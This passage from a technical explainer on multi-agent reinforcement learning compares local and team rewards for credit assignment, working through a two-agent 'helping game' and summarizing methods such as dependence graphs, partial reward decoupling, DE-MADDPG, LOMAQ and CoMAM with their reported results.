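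As before, an agent's own reward is always 1 higher if it doesn't help, so local learners end up with rewards of (1, 1), a team total of 2 instead of 6.

In larger games, even finding an equilibrium can be difficult. The problem is PPAD-complete even with two agents and a single step, which puts it among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time. With a shared reward, finding an equilibrium in a single-step game only requires looking up the highest entry in the reward table.

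### What separate learners can still guarantee

Jiang and colleagues cover two methods that avoid this difficulty. One applies only to certain games, and the other uses a weaker kind of equilibrium.

In Arslan and Yüksel's decentralized Q-learning, agents keep their policies fixed during long phases and sometimes delay a change. The method needs the game to be weakly acyclic, meaning that from any deterministic joint policy, some sequence of switches to best responses, made by one agent at a time, leads to a Nash equilibrium. If such a sequence has $L$ switches and each happens with probability at least $q$, the agents reach the equilibrium in $L$ phases with probability at least $p=q^L$. The probability that they still haven't reached an equilibrium after $M$ runs of $L$ phases is at most $(1-p)^M$, which goes to zero as $M$ grows. Once they reach one, no agent has a reason to change its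 policy.

Some games aren't weakly acyclic. If agent 1 earns 1 when the two agents' choices match and agent 2 earns 1 when they differ, one of them can always gain by switching, so the agents cycle forever. The helping game is weakly acyclic, but the agents reliably reach the bad outcome, where neither helps. If both start by helping and each switches with probability 1/2 per phase, there is a 99.8% chance that both have stopped helping after ten phases. A later version of the method lets agents start their phases at different times, as long as no agent updates much more often than another.

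V-learning works in any game with a fixed number of steps, but is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly with coordinated random choices, in which no agent can gain by committing to a different policy before those choices are made. For each state and time step, an agent adjusts its action probabilities based on past results and adds a bonus to its value estimates for states it has rarely visited. The final plan combines policies saved throughout training, and the agents need a common random seed to follow it.

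To come within $\epsilon$ of such an equilibrium, V-learning needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 S A_{\max}}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ is the number of states and $A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest individual action set. For ten agents with five actions each, the bound therefore contains a factor of 5 instead of the nearly ten million joint actions. The factor $H^5$ is much less favorable, since it is already 100,000 for ten steps.

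V-learning doesn't solve the helping game either. In any plan where an agent sometimes helps, that agent would gain by committing never to help. So the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for neither agent to help.

### A check before using local rewards

Before training with local rewards, a designer can check whether a change by one agent raises its own return exactly when it raises the team's:

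$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})>J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})>J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

The helping game fails this check everywhere, because helping always lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the team's by 2. Difference rewards pass it by design in one-step problems.

In an ordinal potential game, a change of policy by one agent alone benefits that agent exactly when it raises some function of the joint policy, called the potential. If local rewards pass the check, the team objective is such a potential, so every change that benefits the agent making it also raises the team's return. These changes can't cycle, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the game is weakly acyclic and the guarantee for decentralized Q-learning applies. The best joint policy is also an equilibrium.

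Selfish learners can reach the lowest team total even in a game that has a potential. In the helping game, the potential is the number of agents that don't help, and selfish learners reach the lowest total by maximizing it.

Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the best equilibrium. Suppose two agents receive 5 and 3 if both choose A, 2 and 2 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Whenever one agent changes its action, its own reward and the team total move in the same direction. But if both agents choose B, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck at a total of 4 instead of 8. For games like this one, where one joint policy is best for every agent, Jiang and colleagues describe Independent Team Q-learning, which favors that policy in the long run.

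In a simulator, the designer can run the check by replaying the same starting states and random numbers with one agent's policy changed. The designer should compare complete returns, because an action that looks harmless can reduce a teammate's reward many steps later. The designer should also count cases where the team gains but the agent's own return stays the same, since the agent then has no reason to learn the better action.

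Checking individual joint actions may not be enough if agents act randomly. Suppose that when an agent switches actions, it either raises its own reward by 1 and the team's by 3, or lowers its own by 2 and the team's by 1, depending on what its partner does. The two rewards move in the same direction in both cases, but if the cases are equally likely, the agent loses 0.5 on average while the team gains 1. The check should therefore also cover the kinds of random policies agents will use during training.

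### Adding part of the others' rewards

If the local rewards fail the check, the designer can add a share of the other agents' rewards:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i+w\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

With $w=0$ this is the local reward, and with $w=1$ it is the team total. In the helping game, agent 1's rewards become:

| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 helps | $3+3w$ | $4w$ |
| Agent 1 doesn't help | $4$ | $1+w$ |

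If agent 2 helps, helping is better for agent 1 when $3+3w>4$. If agent 2 doesn't, helping is better when $4w>1+w$. Both conditions reduce to $w>1/3$. In general, if helping lowers the helper's local reward by $c$ and raises the others' total by $b$, helping is better when $w>c/b$.

A small weight adds less noise from the other agents, but it also shrinks the agent's gain from helping. Suppose a team has 101 agents, and each can help one particular partner, which changes the helper's and the partner's rewards by the same amounts as before. Suppose also that every reward has independent noise with a variance of 1.

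| Reward used for learning | Change when the agent helps | Noise variance | Variance divided by squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | −1 | 1 | wrong direction |
| Own reward plus 0.4 times all others | 0.2 | 17 | 425 |
| Team total | 2 | 101 | 25 |
| Own reward plus the partner's | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last column is proportional to the number of trials an agent needs to recognize that helping is better. A weight just above the threshold therefore requires many more trials than the full team total. Counting the right partner's reward in full and ignoring all the others requires about one-fiftieth as many trials as the team total, but the algorithm needs to know which agents affect each other.

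### Local and team rewards in level-based foraging

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) compares local and team rewards directly in level-based foraging, where agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece of food only if their combined level is at least the food's. In the standard version, each agent that helps collect the food is rewarded according to its level.

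Le and Ta also created a winner-take-all version in which only the collecting agent with the highest level gets a reward. The food levels require at least two agents to work together. Suppose agents of levels 1 and 2 collect food of level 3. In the standard version, they would receive a third and two thirds of the reward. In the winner-take-all version, the level 2 agent receives the whole reward, even though it couldn't have collected the food alone. The team reward is the same in both versions, so the change affects only agents that learn from local rewards.

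The results depended more on the reward than on the learning algorithm. In the three standard tasks, agents with local rewards generally did better. On a 15-by-15 grid with three agents and four pieces of food, all methods did poorly with the team reward because rewards were rare. With four agents and three pieces of food on the same grid, MAPPO learned an optimal policy from the team reward, but more slowly and less reliably than from local rewards, and QMIX failed to learn effectively from the team reward. On a 10-by-10 grid with three agents, QMIX with the team reward and independent Q-learning with local rewards both found optimal policies, and QMIX was slightly faster.

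MAPPO, IPPO, independent Q-learning and QMIX all failed with local rewards in two of the three winner-take-all tasks, both of which had two agents. Most methods using local rewards did better in the third task, which had three agents.

Averaging over the six tasks hides this difference. The table shows interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results:

| Algorithm | Local rewards | Team reward | Dependence graph |
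|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

IPPO scored almost the same with local and team rewards, but for opposite reasons. The last column shows Le and Ta's own method.

### Counting rewards only once an action can affect them

Le and Ta keep the local rewards separate and use a dependence graph to decide which ones to include in each agent's update. In their basic model, each agent has its own state and a reward that depends only on that state and the agent's own action. The graph has an edge from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $j$ can influence $i$'s next state. These edges can change as the agents move.

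The meeting time $T_{ji}$ is the number of steps before an action by agent $j$ can affect agent $i$. Agent $j$'s policy gradient for the team objective is then

$$\nabla_{\theta_j}J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\left[\nabla\log\pi_j(a_j\mid s_j)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k\ge T_{ji}}\gamma^k r_{i,k}\right],$$

where $\theta_j$ are the parameters of agent $j$'s policy and $r_{i,k}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives $k$ steps after the action. For example, if three agents stand in a line and influence only their neighbors, agent 1's update counts its own rewards immediately, agent 2's from the next step and agent 3's from the step after that.

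Rewards that arrive before the meeting time contribute only noise, so leaving them out doesn't change the gradient on average, and the agents still maximize the team objective. Scalable Actor Critic ignores agents beyond a certain distance, which makes its tables smaller but introduces a small error.

The proof makes the strong assumption that an agent's own state determines which other agents can influence it next. If an unseen agent can suddenly come into range, the graph may leave out a reward that the action affected. Le and Ta acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice but argue that the effect is small if such events are rare.

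They also compare how many samples are needed to make the average squared gradient as small as $\epsilon^2$. Let $\Gamma_j^i$ be the largest expected value of $\gamma^{T_{ji}}$, and let $\Gamma_j$ be its sum over all agents $i$. With the dependence graph, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{N\,\Gamma\,\max_j\Gamma_j\,\log(N/\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^4},\qquad \Gamma=\sum_j\Gamma_j.$$

The bound for the ordinary policy gradient has $N^2$ in place of $\Gamma$. The bound with $\Gamma$ is $N$ times smaller if all agents are independent ($\Gamma=N$), and the two are equal if every action immediately affects everyone ($\Gamma=N^2$). For agents arranged in a line with $\gamma=0.9$, using the graph lowers the bound by a factor of about 1.4 for ten agents and 53 for 1,000.

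One step in the proof incorrectly assumes that the squared size of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their squared sizes. This fails, for example, if all agents receive the same positive reward. Correcting the inequality multiplies both bounds by $N$, so their ratio stays the same. However, both are upper bounds, and they guarantee only a point where the gradient is small. Under an additional condition, this point is close to a Nash equilibrium.

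If the graph is unknown, the algorithm estimates it with a reverse world model. One network predicts agent $j$'s action from $j$'s state, and a second makes the same prediction but also receives agent $i$'s current and next states. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty about $j$'s action by more than 10%, the algorithm draws an edge from $j$ to $i$. With five equally likely actions, for example, the uncertainty is 2.32 bits, so it would have to fall below 2.09 bits.

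Because these estimates are noisy, the algorithm keeps 5% of the weight on rewards that the graph would leave out. This doesn't fully protect against missing edges. In the helping game, a weight of 0.05 is below the required 1/3, so the agents still wouldn't help.

In level-based foraging, the learned graph worked almost as well as one that Le and Ta built by hand. The hand-built graph connected each agent to at most two others within two grid steps. They also tested known graphs on a task where one hub agent's reward measured how well the whole team covered the landmarks. Each other agent was rewarded only for being near a landmark. The team reward worked well for small teams but scaled poorly. Local rewards scaled better, and the dependence graph did well at all team sizes.

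The method brought no overall improvement on SMAClite, an open-source version of the StarCraft challenge. Local rewards there went to agents that damaged or killed an enemy, which can encourage them to steal kills from teammates. MAPPO did better with the team reward or the dependence graph than with local rewards when 25 marines fought 30, but on the corridor map it did better with local rewards or the dependence graph than with the team reward. QMIX, which used the team reward, did well on all six maps. Le and Ta suspect that poorly chosen settings made MAPPO unstable.

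### Dropping the rewards of unaffected agents

An earlier method makes a simpler decision about each pair of agents. In *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021), Freed, Kapoor and colleagues remove all of agent $j$'s future rewards from agent $i$'s update if $i$'s current action affects none of them. Otherwise, they keep all of $j$'s future rewards, even those that arrive before the action can have any effect.

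To find out which agents matter, the method trains a critic that predicts every agent's future reward. The critic's attention weights set how much each agent's observation and action count in each prediction. If agent $i$'s weight in the prediction for agent $j$ is below a threshold, agent $i$ ignores $j$'s reward at that step. The threshold starts at zero and rises to 0.01 over the first 15,000 episodes, which gives the critic time to learn useful weights.

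In one test, Freed and colleagues put 30 agents into pairs and rewarded each agent only for its partner's progress toward a goal. Because an agent's actions didn't affect its own reward, selfish learners made no significant progress. Partial reward decoupling learned faster and reached a higher reward than a version that used all the agents' rewards. COMA learned faster still but was unstable.

They also measured the variance of the gradient on this task, using the same networks for both versions and 100 separate episodes for each estimate. Late in training, decoupling reduced the variance by more than a factor of ten. This is plausible, because using one reward instead of 30 would reduce the variance by a factor of 30 if all the rewards were equally noisy and independent.

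In another test, agents had to cross a square without colliding. Freed and colleagues varied who paid for a collision:

| Who receives the penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| The two agents that collide | Selfish agents learned fastest at first, but both selfish and shared-reward learning later became unstable |
| All agents except those two | Selfish agents learned a poor policy, and decoupling did slightly better than the shared reward |
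| The colliding agents' other teammates, with three teams of eight | Decoupling did much better than both alternatives |

The first row shows that local rewards can encourage cooperation if agents are penalized for the harm they cause. In the last row, each action affects only one of the three teams, so decoupling can remove more noise than it can in the second row.

Attention weights are only an indirect measure of influence. If the critic wrongly gives a relevant agent a low weight, the method drops that agent's reward, and the learning agent becomes more selfish.

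### Separate critics for team and local rewards

Sometimes the local rewards describe an additional goal rather than parts of the team reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) studies four bodyguards that protect a moving person from ten bystanders. The team reward measures how well their formation reduces the threat. Each bodyguard also receives a local reward of −1 whenever it is too close to the person or too far away.

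The obvious approach is to combine the two as $\alpha r_{\text{team}}+(1-\alpha)r_i$. According to Sheikh and Bölöni, learning can then alternate between the two goals, especially if one reward is rare, and finding a good $\alpha$ takes many training runs. Their method, DE-MADDPG, trains a global critic $Q^g$ on the team reward and a local critic $Q_i$ for each agent. The agent changes its policy $\pi_i$ in the direction

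$$\mathbb E\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(o_i)\left(\nabla_{a_i}Q^g(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)+\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(o_i,a_i)\right)\right].$$

The table shows average returns over 1,000 episodes, where values closer to zero are better. The improved version adds prioritized experience replay, which trains more often on surprising experience, and a second global critic that reduces overestimation.

| Scenario | Team return: MADDPG | DE-MADDPG | Improved version | Local return: MADDPG | DE-MADDPG |
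|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 | −1.44 | −0.30 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 | −1.46 | −0.22 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 | −1.23 | −0.18 |
| Single attacker | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.31 |

In the three harder scenarios, plain DE-MADDPG reduced the team penalty by 17% to 22% compared with the MADDPG baseline. The improved version reduced it by 36% to 42%, but the baseline didn't have the same improvements, so the plain version is a fairer test of separate critics. The effect on the local reward was much larger. Keeping the right distance is easy to learn on its own, but MADDPG did it badly when it learned from the combined reward.

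The team and local rewards still need a relative weight when each has its own critic. If both critics were exact, adding their gradients would give the same update as learning from $r_{\text{team}}+r_i$. That sum weights the two rewards equally, so doubling the size of the local penalty would change the result. Separate critics help because each has a simpler reward to predict.

The helping game shows how such a sum compares with the weight $w$. If each agent receives $r_i+\beta(r_1+r_2)$, its own reward counts $1+\beta$ times and its partner's $\beta$ times, so

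$$w=\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

Helping is best if $\beta>1/2$. Equal weighting, with $\beta=1$, gives $w=1/2$ and is therefore enough.

### Local rewards in value decomposition

Value-decomposition methods such as QMIX normally train on the team reward. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2022) introduces LOMAQ, which divides the agents into groups and trains a separate value function on each group's reward. As in QMIX, each agent $i$ has a utility $U_i$ for its own actions, and the value $F_J$ of group $J$ must never decrease when any of these utilities increases. LOMAQ uses the same kind of decomposition as QMIX if all agents form one group, and learns directly from the local rewards if each agent forms its own group.

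During training, the algorithm moves each $F_J$ toward

$$y_J=\sum_{j\in J}r_j+\gamma\max_{\mathbf a'}F_J\big(U_1(s_1',a_1'),\dots,U_N(s_N',a_N')\big).$$

Every $F_J$ rises with the same utilities, so the agents maximize every group's value at once when each chooses the action with its highest $U_i$. This requires the team's highest value to equal the sum of the groups' highest values, which Zohar and colleagues call the Q-summation maximization condition.

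The condition fails if different groups' rewards are highest under different joint actions. In the helping game, each agent can get a reward of 4, but they can't both get it at once because the highest team total is 6. Each agent's reward is highest when only the other agent helps, so no single pair of utilities can lead to actions that maximize both rewards. LOMAQ can therefore represent this game only if both agents belong to one group. More generally, agents with conflicting interests need to be in the same group, even though smaller groups make learning easier.

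Zohar and colleagues quantify this advantage for a simpler problem, in which a learner sees some information about the situation, chooses one of $K$ actions for each agent and receives noisy rewards for each group. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best actions, is bounded in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\sum_J K^{|J|}},$$

where $|J|$ is the number of agents in group $J$. For 15 agents with two actions each, the sum is 30 if every agent has its own group and 32,768 if all are in one group. This part of the bound is therefore about 33 times smaller with separate groups.

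In their main experiments, Zohar and colleagues used 15 agents. In one task, each agent balanced a pole on a cart connected to neighboring carts by springs. An agent received a reward of 1 for every step its own pole stayed up, but its movements also pushed and pulled its neighbors. In the other task, agents tried to cover landmarks within limited, partly overlapping areas. Independent Q-learning with local rewards learned quickly in both tasks but settled on worse policies. LOMAQ learned faster and achieved better final results than all the methods tested that used the team reward.

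LOMAQ can also learn local rewards if only the team reward is available. It trains one network per agent so that the networks' predictions add up to the team reward. This slowed learning slightly in both tasks, but the final results were about the same.

The additive prediction can be wrong if agents' contributions overlap. When two agents stood on one landmark, the team reward was 1, but the two learned rewards added up to 2. Adding a joint term that depends on both agents corrected the total, but that term then accounted for the entire reward, and the individual rewards became zero. Zohar and colleagues solved this by penalizing the joint term, so that the individual rewards account for as much of the team reward as they can.

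### Mixed rewards for memory agents

In *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a mixture of local and team rewards to language-model agents that remember long conversations. Their system, CoMAM, has three agents that work in sequence:

- The extraction agent records important facts. Its local reward measures how many relevant facts it found and how much irrelevant material it included.
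- The profile agent summarizes the user's lasting preferences, and another language model scores the summary.
- The retrieval agent selects memories and answers a question. Its local reward measures whether it selected the right memories.

The team reward $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In each attempt, agent $n$ learns from

$$\tilde r_n=r_n+w_nR,\qquad w_n=\frac{e^{v_n}}{\sum_m e^{v_m}}.$$

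To calculate $v_n$, the algorithm makes several attempts at the same question and ranks them twice, once by the agent's local reward and once by the team reward. $v_n$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher the more closely the two rankings agree. With three agents, each weight must therefore lie between 0.16 and 0.58.

The rankings are only a rough version of the alignment check. All the agents may have behaved differently from one attempt to the next, so agreement doesn't prove that one agent caused the better answer. The weights may also be the reverse of what is needed, because an agent whose local reward already agrees with the team reward needs little correction but gets a larger share of the team reward than an agent whose local reward is misleading.

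On PersonaMem, a test of questions about long conversations, CoMAM with a Qwen model answered 64%, 70% and 66% of questions correctly for conversations of 32,000, 128,000 and one million tokens. The best earlier systems reached 59%, 60% and 60%. These results compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of mixing the rewards. CoMAM also trains all its agents together, which Mao and colleagues found gave more accurate answers than training each agent separately.

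The weights add up to 1, so the average share of the team reward shrinks as the designer adds agents. In the helping game, with the team total as $R$, an agent would have a reason to help only if its weight were above 1/2. Two weights that add up to 1 can't both exceed 1/2, so at most one agent would help, and the team would earn 4 instead of 6.
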